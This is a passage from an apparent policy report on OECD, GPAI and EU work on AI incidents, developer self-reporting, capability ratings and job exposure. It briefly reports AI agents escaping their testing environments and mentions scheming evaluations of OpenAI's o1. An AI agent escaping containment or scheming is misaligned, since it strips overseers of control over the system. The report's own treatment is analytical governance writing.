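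Wyckoff's former employer, the OECD, gained from the merger he was defending, and he credits it with filling the gap that GPAI had left. GPAI's experts gave a much more favourable account. In the November 2022 *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, the group's chair wrote that they had "delivered cutting-edge research and applied AI projects". The chair's foreword is no more independent than Wyckoff's article, but the long list of future-of-work reports shows that the experts were at least productive. The changes at Sama also count against the harshest reading of Wyckoff's criticism.

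His account of the organisation has better support. GPAI tried and failed in 2023 to negotiate a new hosting agreement. In its merger paper, it promised lower costs, less duplication and simpler administration, but it didn't blame the centres. Members wanted the new partnership to make it easier to work with the centres, and the Executive Council asked for the centres' role to be clarified before it approved the plan.

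### The merger with the OECD

The hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023, and members extended it by six months while they considered what to do. A working group, initially of 18 members, proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or creating a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. The Executive Council chose the partnership in March 2024 and approved the detailed terms on 26 June, four days before the extension ended.

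GPAI announced the result in New Delhi that July. According to the OECD (2024), the partnership brought together 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members and six others (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). They participate on an equal footing, decide by consensus and follow OECD procedures. Countries that don't already contribute to the OECD's main budget pay €20,000 a year. The members aren't fully equal, though, because OECD members adopt the partnership's budget as part of the overall OECD budget.

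The largest change for the experts was in how a report is published. The OECD secretariat now drafts an outline with experts, takes comments from a steering group and then from the Plenary, where all member governments sit, and writes the full text. The Plenary must approve the text before it can appear as a GPAI publication. Governments should therefore take the reports more seriously than before, but a single government can delay one.

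Under the merger paper, the three centres and other experts can also run projects outside the official programme under a separate, affiliated brand, provided that members have three weeks to comment. These projects receive no money from the common budget. This partly settles the old dispute, since experts can still publish their own advice without presenting it as the view of governments.

### Work since the merger

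Malta and Saudi Arabia have since joined the partnership, and its expert community has more than 500 members. Its ministerial council met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside India's AI summit.

GPAI's output since the merger is easy to overestimate because the OECD's website dates many of the future-of-work reports 21 May 2025, including some that the group wrote for summits in 2021 and 2022. Newer work includes the Latin American interviews and a comparison of discussions about generative AI and jobs in Asia, Europe and Latin America. The SAFE reports also came out in 2025, but the experts had planned them before the merger, so the reports did not go through the new approval process.

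Some GPAI work still follows the older process. GPAI's *Annual Report AI for Informal Sector Workers*, on a project led from India, came out in November 2025 after the future-of-work group agreed to release it. It states that the opinions are the experts' own and that GPAI is "a separate entity from the OECD", although the two had joined forces more than a year earlier.

A network of observatories that began at the Paris AI summit in 2025 also continues research on AI at work. The OECD's *AI Work labs* (2026) describes it as a voluntary platform through which publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profits share knowledge and monitor AI's effects on work. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center ended SAFE in late 2024 and planned a new project on generative AI under the 2025 work plan, which member governments had approved through the OECD, according to the centre's *SAFE Project*.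 The SAFE experts proposed to keep monitoring the safety of generative AI and AI agents as an informal activity outside GPAI's official projects.

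## How the OECD counts AI incidents and collects developers' reports

Two OECD projects deal more directly with frontier models than the OECD's work on policies and compute does, though neither tests them. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counts AI-related harms and near misses reported in the news. The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, through which it publishes what companies write about their own safety practices.

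### Incidents and hazards

The OECD first had to decide what counts as an incident. In the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
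- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is an incident, while one running a red light at an empty crossing is a hazard. The paper also uses the terms "serious incident", "serious hazard" and "disaster" for more severe cases.

The OECD's broad definition of an incident includes harm from systems that work as intended, such as a voice-cloning program used for fraud. A copyright violation and a fatal crash each count as one incident, so the total does not measure how serious the harm was.

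Hazards matter more for frontier models because they include events during development. For instance, the monitor has an October 2026 entry on the recent escapes of AI agents from their testing environments. Such a case qualifies even if nobody was harmed. But a hazard must be an event, so a model's ability to help design a pathogen can enter the monitor only if somebody demonstrates or uses it and a journalist writes about it.

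### From news articles to entries

The monitor's raw material comes from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. It groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags each event with topics. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what has happened to these events since November 2024:

1. The OECD's software retrieves events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". There are about 1,000 a day.
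2. Two OpenAI models classify the event summaries. The smaller, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and GPT-4o checks the rest.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. It works from three articles, which the software chooses by the ranking of the outlets in their own countries.
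5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

Because real incidents are rare among the 1,000 events, even a small error rate could distort the count. If ten events a day were genuine and the models wrongly accepted 1% of the other 990, they would add about ten false entries and double the total. The models read the articles as well as the summaries, which should remove many mistakes, but they may make the same mistake both times. The OECD's methodology page gives no error rates.

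The models also rely on journalists' reporting, which the OECD does not independently verify. If an article wrongly blames AI for a power cut, the monitor may therefore record an AI incident.

The monitor may also count a long-running story more than once. The software collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. If a chatbot harms someone in March, the family sues in June and a court rules the next year, the monitor could count one harm three times unless the comparison with existing entries catches the repeats.

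### Why the count can rise without more harm

In 2025 the OECD's methodology page gave two figures for the number of incidents and hazards its monitor records each day, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. These would amount to about 3,650 and 10,950 entries a year. One figure may be older than the other, but the page does not explain the difference.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that some themes have taken a growing share of the coverage, some have taken a shrinking share, and some have drawn coverage only for a time. A theme's share can fall even as its number of cases rises. If privacy cases rose from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, for example, their share would fall from 20% to 10%.

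The separate, crowd-sourced AI Incident Database also shows growth. TIME reports that incidents in the database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. It attributes part of the rise to increased media coverage. The database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news reports, so agreement between them would only weakly confirm a trend.

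A simple formula shows how coverage affects such counts:

entries = harmful events × share that the press reports × share of those that the monitor recognises

Suppose there are 10,000 harmful events a year, the press reports 2% of them, and the monitor detects 80% of the reported ones. It will have 160 entries. If editors become more interested in AI and report 4% the next year, the monitor will have 320 entries, although the amount of harm is the same. The count for a common harm could also fall while the harm spreads, because a newspaper that reports the first deepfake scam in a town may not report the fiftieth.

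A real increase in harm could reflect wider use of AI rather than more dangerous systems. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so total harm would have roughly doubled even if each user caused only as much harm as before. The monitor's methods also changed. It used older machine-learning techniques before November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying the earlier entries to make the two periods comparable.

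### Failures that stay out of the news

The OECD's *AI Incidents* page explains that the monitor started with incidents reported in the press because many others never become public. It describes the cases covered in the media and academic publications as probably only a small subset of all AI incidents.

Some harms go unreported because the victims don't know about them. A job applicant rejected by faulty screening software, for example, will usually just receive a refusal. Other failures happen inside companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a 2026 Anthropic risk report included a redacted incident. Journalists could report that the incident existed, but they didn't have enough detail for anyone to classify it or learn from it.

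Outside researchers also find flaws that they don't report. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, blame the lack of legal protection for independent testers and the lack of a system for reporting flaws. Some researchers tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Reports of these flaws would be the most useful to a government, since researchers can find them before anyone is harmed.

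The OECD's common reporting framework, which the ITU says came out in early 2025, could fill part of this gap. Its 29 criteria specify what to record about an incident. If regulators in Canada and Japan both used them, they could more easily recognise that the same product had failed in both countries. The monitor already uses some of the criteria, such as industry and affected groups. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

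A list of criteria doesn't give anyone a reason to report, however. A company that expects a report to lead to a fine, for instance, may say as little as the law allows. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who must report to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. Common criteria help with comparison, but governments would still have to settle most of these questions.

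### Who answers the Hiroshima questionnaire

The second project collects information directly from companies. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), named after that year's summit. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The resulting questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page.

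Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part, but most other participants were not frontier developers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 of the reports, of which nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Three came from businesses with fewer than ten employees. A table in the paper lists a 14-page report from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, four pages longer than Anthropic's.

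By 19 November, the OECD had listed another 35 reports from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported again, and the Canadian developer Cohere had joined. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not report in either round. The first round's rules excluded Chinese developers by limiting participation to countries that belong to the OECD or GPAI or adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.

The OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations pledged to complete the second version of the questionnaire when it was launched in May 2026. Only about 20 of them had a new report on the list by 19 November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those without one.

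### Questions, answers and checks

The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* begins by asking how a company classifies and identifies risks, and how it tests whether a model is fit for "moving beyond the development stage". Later questions cover the use of outside experts, risk metrics and secure testing environments. Another asks whether a company's public documentation includes the results of its safety evaluations, but none of these questions requires the company to enter those results.

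The OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, and that taking part does not certify that a company follows the code. Skipping these checks keeps the process cheap to run and probably encourages companies to join, but readers have to rely on each company's own account of what it does.

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 reports. Larger developers tended to have more advanced systems for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). The evidence was the companies' own descriptions, so the difference may partly reflect larger developers having more staff to write about such systems.

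Bogen and colleagues were more critical, finding most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one focused on specific models. The lack of model-level detail is a serious limitation for anyone interested in capability, because models differ in their abilities and a company-wide description can't show what any one of them can do.

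Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measures and stating whether anyone had independently audited the answers. Companies may resist closer comparison. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected.

The second version makes answers easier to count by combining tick boxes with written explanations. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), a blog post by OECD staff, introduces the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. A follow-up post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026), found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying risks from agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can access, and not just the model.

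That last figure is useful because an agent with access to a company's email can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. But the 31 organisations include the Paris transport operator RATP as well as OpenAI, and all are weighted equally. The percentages therefore describe a mixed group of volunteers and are weak evidence about frontier developers.

### OpenAI's answer on capability evaluation

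OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025) is one of the fuller reports from a frontier developer. In it, the company says it evaluates models for chemical, biological and cyber risks and for their ability to act autonomously. A model that scores "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further.

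The report also describes outside testing. More than 100 people, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its release. The US and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, also tested OpenAI's models. For o1, METR examined autonomy and AI research tasks, and Apollo looked for scheming.

An outside tester who wanted to check or repeat this work would need much more:

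| What a tester needs to know | What OpenAI's answers on risk and testing disclose |
|---|---|
| Which abilities the company tested | Four broad areas |
| The tasks, and what counts as success | Nothing specific |
| Which version of the model, with which safeguards | Testers of GPT-4o saw several versions, with different levels of safeguards; no link between versions and findings |
| Tools, instructions and number of attempts | Nothing |
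| Scores, and human results for comparison | Scorecards exist, but the answers contain no scores |
| The score that counts as "High" or "Critical" | The consequences of each level, but not where it begins |
| What access outside testers had, and for how long | "Several months" for GPT-4o; nothing on terms for the institutes, METR or Apollo |

Suppose OpenAI had given a model one attempt at each cyber task, without tools, and rated it below "High". A tester who allowed 50 attempts with a full set of hacking tools might reach a different conclusion. Both could accurately write that they had "evaluated cyber risks", and readers of the two reports could not tell why the conclusions differed.

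The form didn't ask OpenAI for most of this, and the company links to longer documents. Its system cards, which accompany new models, describe some metrics and test results, and its *Preparedness Framework* has a chapter on measuring capabilities. These documents also have gaps. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers' openness, gave the company zero for explaining how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. Testers need some of this information to judge whether a model solved a problem or saw the answer in training.

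Anthropic relied even more heavily on other documents, answering nearly all the questions on risk and testing in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) by referring readers to its website. The company can update the site at any time, so a reader in 2026 can't be sure what the answer was in 2025. However, Anthropic discloses more elsewhere than this ten-page report suggests. Its August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages and revealed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

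A government would learn more about a frontier model from the developer's own publications than from the OECD's questionnaire, but the developer chooses what those publications include. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had gained the power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not used it. The OECD has no comparable power over any developer, whereas the EU can legally require information and evaluate models itself.

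## How model capability was rated from published results

In April 2018 the European Commission promised to benchmark what AI systems could do, and AI Watch acted on the promise with a database called the AIcollaboratory. The OECD made a separate attempt with its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025. Both projects relied on test results produced by others. This gave them far more results than their own staff could have generated, but limited them to abilities that others had chosen to test and report. José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia helped design the AIcollaboratory and, according to OECD (2025), the technical report on the indicators, also co-authored the indicators.

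### A database of benchmark results

An AI system's score on one task can be a poor guide to its performance on the next. In *Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies*, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020) explain that even after a system solves a task, researchers find it hard to predict whether they could repeat the success with different data, more noise or less computing power. A program that reads clear handwriting perfectly might fail on blurred photographs of the same pages. The three researchers concluded that policymakers had no way of assessing what AI could do, and they set out to assess it using a large number of published results.

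The researchers planned to take most of their data from websites that already tracked such results. The largest was Papers with Code, which collected machine-learning papers with their scores and released its data weekly for anyone to reuse. Two others were a set of AI metrics from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and OpenML, a platform where researchers share datasets and experiments. Software downloaded the results if a site offered its data directly and otherwise extracted them from its web pages. The researchers then had to clean the results and convert them to a common format.

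The database listed AI systems, tasks used to test them, and the scores the systems had achieved on those tasks. By 25 November 2019 it held 1,800 systems, 581 tasks and 6,720 results, an average of fewer than four results per system. If every system had attempted every task, there would have been more than a million results, so the database covered at most 0.6% of the possible combinations.

The missing results were probably skewed toward poor ones, because developers choose which tests to run and have good reason to publish favourable results. The database also had nothing on abilities for which nobody had written a benchmark.

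### From tasks to abilities

Psychologists face a similar problem with people. Nobody can observe a person's numerical ability directly, so they infer it from the answers to many questions. In *Tracking AI* (2020), a short conference paper, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez propose treating AI in the same way, with capabilities as hidden variables that connect systems to the tasks they can do. They refer to item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school tests. In one common version, the probability that a test-taker succeeds at a task is

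P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A system with an ability of 1.5 would succeed 73% of the time and one with an ability of 0.5 only 27% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the figures would be 56% and 44%, and the task would hardly distinguish the two systems.

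Statisticians need results from many systems on the same tests to estimate these values. A database with so few results per system is poorly suited to this, and the screenshots that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues published show benchmark scores rather than estimates of ability.

The researchers also had to decide which tasks belonged to which ability. A question about a photograph, for example, could test vision or language. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that no single hierarchy is correct, so they let each task belong to several groupings. This represents overlapping tasks better than forcing each into one category, but users who chose different groupings could reach different conclusions about how fast AI was improving at an ability such as reasoning.

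One chart let users select a task, such as image classification, and see how different systems had scored on its benchmarks. Another showed progress on one benchmark over time and highlighted the best systems. Neither chart could show whether the latest record came from a more generally capable system or from one with more data and computing power. The researchers recognised this and wanted to record the data and computing power used next to the scores, but AI papers usually left out this information.

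The plan included an annual update of the database, an annual report on AI's progress and two workshops a year. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues knew that projects of this kind often run out of funding or popularity and "are soon discontinued". They wrote in the conference paper that being part of AI Watch would ensure the tool's "future stability and continuity". AI Watch ended two years later. In May 2026 the tool's official page, AI Watch's *AI Collaboratory*, still described the tool as "being developed". The Joint Research Centre returned to the subject in 2025 with a review of benchmarks.

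### Technology readiness levels

AI Watch also rated how close AI technologies were to practical use. Engineers often measure this with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that originated at NASA. At level 1, scientists have observed a technology's basic principles, and at level 9, people have shown that it works in normal operation. According to AI Watch, the Joint Research Centre's report *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* used examples to place an illustrative set of AI technologies on this scale.

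The level depends heavily on how broadly one defines the technology. A program that translates weather bulletins and one that reliably interprets any conversation are both "machine translation", but the first could reach level 9 while the second was still a laboratory project.

Readiness is also different from capability. A simple customer-service chatbot that thousands of companies use would be at level 9, well above a dangerous frontier model that had never left its developer's laboratory. The scale is useful to officials deciding whether to invest in a technology, but it could mislead those worried about unreleased models.

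### Nine abilities and five levels

The OECD came to the subject through its tests for people, assessing in 2016 whether AI could handle its Survey of Adult Skills, which covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving. A broader project on AI and the future of skills began with an expert workshop in October 2020. Révai, a member of the team, described a plan to run trial tasks in 2021, systematically assess the full range of capabilities in 2022 and 2023, and eventually provide regular updates.

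The page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project also lists an eight-page paper from July 2023 that compared OpenAI's GPT with 15-year-olds on PISA, the OECD's international school test. This comparison is probably the closest the project came to examining a leading model directly.

The team published the indicators on 3 June 2025 to make existing evidence understandable to people outside the field. *From PISA to AI*, a blog post by the team, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A minister can't tell from this score whether the model could negotiate a contract or manage a class of rowdy children.

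The team therefore compared AI with nine broad human abilities rather than with work tasks, which many labour economists use, because there are thousands of tasks and most require several abilities at once. The OECD also argues that human abilities change little over time, so the scales should stay useful as AI advances. That is true of the scales, but the ratings go out of date as quickly as any benchmark score.

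Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving documents with a search engine. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are supposed to mark differences in kind, not just higher scores. The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence.

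A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped build the scales. In late 2024 another 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the work, some looking at the whole framework and others at individual scales.

To rate AI, the experts looked for formal tests, competitions and studies of particular systems. Language and vision have had benchmarks for decades, but social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments, so the experts used their own judgement there. They also estimated performance at the higher levels of other scales, where good tests were often missing.

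The OECD gives AI a level only if its performance is robust and reliable, so one impressive demonstration is not enough. However, the OECD says in its chapter on methods that AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, but requires only "most aspects" in its overview of the results. The difference affects at least one rating. Large language models received level 3 for language even though the experts found that they lacked well-formed analytical reasoning, often made up facts (hallucination) and could not learn as they went along. On a strict reading of "all aspects", they would have stayed at level 2.

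### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD placed AI at level 2 or 3 in every domain:

| Domain | Level | Systems behind the rating | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Weak analytical reasoning, hallucination, no learning during use |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and similar models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO | Models have no body and limited social perception; robots solve only basic problems |
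| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning and checking programs | Language models can read everyday problems but are too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | Google's AlphaZero | Language models, at level 2, stay close to existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and AI agents | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | No gradual learning from contact with the world |
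| Vision | 3 | Leading vision systems | Unreliable when lighting or objects vary greatly |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | Clutter and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Tasks with many steps and reliable work with people |

Each rating describes the best system in that domain, so no single system reached the rated level in all nine domains. This can be misleading. The creativity rating, for example, is based on AlphaZero, a 2017 program that found surprising strategies in board games, while the language models that most people use were a level lower. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary on an EU website, lists creativity among the areas where AI lags, although creativity has the same official rating as language.

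The ratings cluster at levels 2 and 3 partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put the steps that AI had already taken at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, so AI was bound to land in the lower half or the middle. A rating of 2 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI has 40% of the human ability, and a 2 in both problem solving and manipulation doesn't mean that AI is equally good at them.

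### Problem solving, from evidence to rating

Problem solving is an example of how the experts turned evidence into a rating. At level 2, a system can combine calculation with reasoning about things like space and time, and can predict how a situation might develop. It can solve complex professional problems if somebody has already expressed them in the field's standard terms. One requirement of level 3 is that the system can solve problems described in ordinary language.

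The experts considered two kinds of system. The first was symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. Given a formal list of lorries, depots and delivery times, a symbolic planner can find a better schedule than any person could. The OECD describes such programs as superhuman in narrow areas, including logistics planning and checking that a design meets its specification. But if a manager described the same delivery problem in a rambling email, somebody would have to translate it into a formal list before the planner could use it. The experts rated symbolic AI at level 2.

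The second kind was the large language model. It could read the email, which meets part of the level 3 description, but might invent a depot or forget a deadline. The experts judged these models too brittle for level 3, even the preview version of o1, an early model trained to reason through problems in steps. According to *From PISA to AI*, language models received only level 1. The domain received the higher of the two ratings, level 2.

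Hallucination kept language models from reaching level 3 on the problem-solving scale but not on the language scale. The difference may be justified, because the models met most of the level 3 description for language and only some of it for problem solving. However, the overview doesn't give the number of aspects the models met in each description, so readers can't check where it drew the line between "some" and "most".

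The example also shows why a program can outperform every human and still be rated level 2. The scales measure which kinds of things AI can do, and the OECD treats doing them faster or more accurately than people as a separate matter. This makes sense for studying jobs, but it is a serious weakness for anyone concerned about frontier models. A model that found security flaws a thousand times faster than a human specialist could be extremely dangerous without moving up a level. None of the nine domains is specific to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

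### Objections and the OECD's replies

The OECD published the indicators as a beta version and acknowledged weaknesses raised in the peer review. It says its technical report also addresses early feedback from computer scientists and policymakers.

One problem is that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, which can produce very different ratings. An AI system that plays the piano better than most adults might still be far worse than a professional. The OECD acknowledges this and promises either to use a consistent standard or to choose one deliberately for each scale.

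The scales are also inconsistent. On the knowledge scale, AI stops hallucinating only at level 5. On the metacognition scale, it begins to evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3, while on the language scale critical thinking appears at level 5. The OECD attributes these differences to experts' different views of how hard the problem is, and says it may harmonise the scales later. Until it does, one technical advance could raise AI's rating by a level in one domain but not in another.

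A more basic objection is that the ratings rely on expert judgement. Two careful experts could easily disagree about whether a system's social skills deserve a 2 or a 3, and without a test there is no obvious way to settle the matter. The OECD concedes that many researchers may disagree with its ratings and invites them to get in touch. It has also opened an online collection where researchers can submit benchmarks for its staff and experts to review. This may improve the evidence, but only if researchers volunteer their work, as the AIcollaboratory did.

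The OECD's reply is least convincing on independence. The OECD says the indicators give policymakers the tools to "independently verify claims" from technology leaders, but for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and DeepSeek's R1, the overview cites the developers' own publications. The experts' independent interpretation of the evidence has some value, but they could not verify a company's score without access to the model and a test of their own.

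The technical report added a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD had left out of the beta version. It remains a draft.

### The age of the ratings

The ratings were seven months old when the OECD published them. In that time, DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model that briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, and OpenAI released o3. Both were reasoning models, and the OECD's rating for problem solving had depended on whether language models could reason reliably. The project team postponed assessing both models until the next edition.

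The seven months included necessary expert review and editing, but the field had started to change quickly. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Yoshua Bengio and Carina Prunkl describe major progress in reasoning models since January 2025, especially on complex problems whose answers are easy to check. By the time they wrote, developers were training all major general-purpose models as reasoning models.

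Later results make the ratings even more out of date. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a set of notes on Stanford University's annual review, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. This benchmark uses automatic tests to check whether a model has fixed real software faults. Several models also matched or exceeded human results on doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics and problems that combine text with images.

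These scores don't translate directly into OECD levels, which depend on reliable performance. But level 1 is for trivial problems that AI solved long ago, and repairing unfamiliar software isn't trivial. The level 1 rating for language models on problem solving is therefore clearly out of date, and the overall rating of 2 probably is too. The language rating also looks doubtful, since weak analytical reasoning was one of the main reasons for putting the models at the bottom of level 3. The new results have much less bearing on manipulation and robotic intelligence.

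AI agents have also changed since they were rated. In November 2024 the experts put them at level 2 for metacognition, and the OECD left agents released in 2025 to the next edition. By October 2026 the OECD's incident monitor had an entry on agents that had escaped from their testing environments, but the OECD had not yet published a rating of the new agents' capabilities.

### Job exposure based on the ratings

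The OECD meanwhile used the indicators to study jobs. On 1 April 2026, at the conference session *AI's Implications for work* (OECD, 2026), it presented a database on what AI means for different occupations. A working paper released on 26 May (OECD, 2026) compares the level of each ability that an occupation requires with the level AI has reached, and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap" index. Occupations with smaller gaps are more exposed. The technical report had contained a similar idea, called the "AI Catch-Up Index".

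The paper covers about 900 occupations. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports these averages for groups of occupations:

| Occupations | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 |

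Billing clerks and data entry workers had gaps of around zero, meaning that AI roughly matched the abilities their jobs required. A gap of zero does not mean the job will disappear. As Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains, the OECD measures potential exposure, and the effect on employment also depends on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology.

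The age of the ratings could affect the results. Suppose, as an invented example, that the index adds up the levels by which AI falls short, and that an insurance job requires level 3 in language, problem solving and social interaction. On the published ratings, AI is one level short in both problem solving and social interaction, so the gap is 2. If AI has since reached level 3 in problem solving, the true gap is 1, half of what the index shows. Adding levels also assumes that one step on the language scale is worth the same as one step on the vision scale, which nobody has shown.

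The OECD had published no newer ratings by May 2026, so the index appears to use those from November 2024. According to Wealth Professional, the OECD found that if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business, finance and parts of management. If the cognitive ratings are already a level behind, those occupations are already highly exposed. Governments that use the index to plan training should therefore consider the one-level scenario as well as the main results.

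### Planned updates and tests

In June 2025 the OECD set out a timetable for keeping the indicators current. Most of it was for 2026:

| Planned activity | Due | Public sign of it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First update of the ratings | Early 2026 | No new ratings |
| Study of likely breakthroughs | 2026 | No results |
| Monthly survey of experts | Launch in 2026 | No results |
| Workshop on missing tests | 2026 | No announcement or report |
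| Start of test development | 2027 | Not yet due |

There is fairly strong evidence that the update was delayed. In early 2026 the project team asked for benchmarks and research partners in the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which still described the indicators as a beta version. In June the OECD project page listed no new ratings, and its latest publication was the exposure measure. In September, when the ratings were 22 months old, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, described the indicators as "currently published in beta form".

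The evidence on the survey and the workshop is weaker. The OECD had planned to recruit a panel of experts during 2025 and question them every month, following a University of Chicago survey of economists. It could have started the panel or held the workshop without announcing either. But the monthly survey was supposed to give the public early warning of new abilities, which it can't do if the results stay private.

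The call for evidence may explain part of the delay. Its two priorities for 2026 are updating the indicators from public evidence and linking AI capabilities to job tasks. The team has finished a large piece of work on linking capabilities to tasks. The call doesn't mention a testing programme.

That programme would be the biggest change in the OECD's approach. At the workshop, experts were to identify levels on the scales that had no adequate test and discuss how to fill the gaps. Development would begin in 2027, with the long-term aim of producing "independent and authoritative" results. *From PISA to AI* calls the eventual goal "a PISA for AI". The OECD has not publicly changed the 2027 date, but without the workshop its staff would have to choose what to test before they could start.

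PISA is a reasonable example to follow in some ways, because the OECD has 25 years of experience in writing fair questions and comparing the results. But the OECD could design a good test of social skills and still not know whether an AI model can help somebody attack a power grid. It wants to fill gaps in scales of human ability so that governments can plan for changes in work and education. Its published plan does not include evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

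## How EU law brought model evaluation to the Joint Research Centre

The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, two years after AI Watch ended, and gave the European Commission legal powers over AI models. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, which the Joint Research Centre now advises on how to classify and test models. This work brings the Centre much closer to measuring model capability, although others run the tests.

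### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies that put these models on the EU market, called providers, must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

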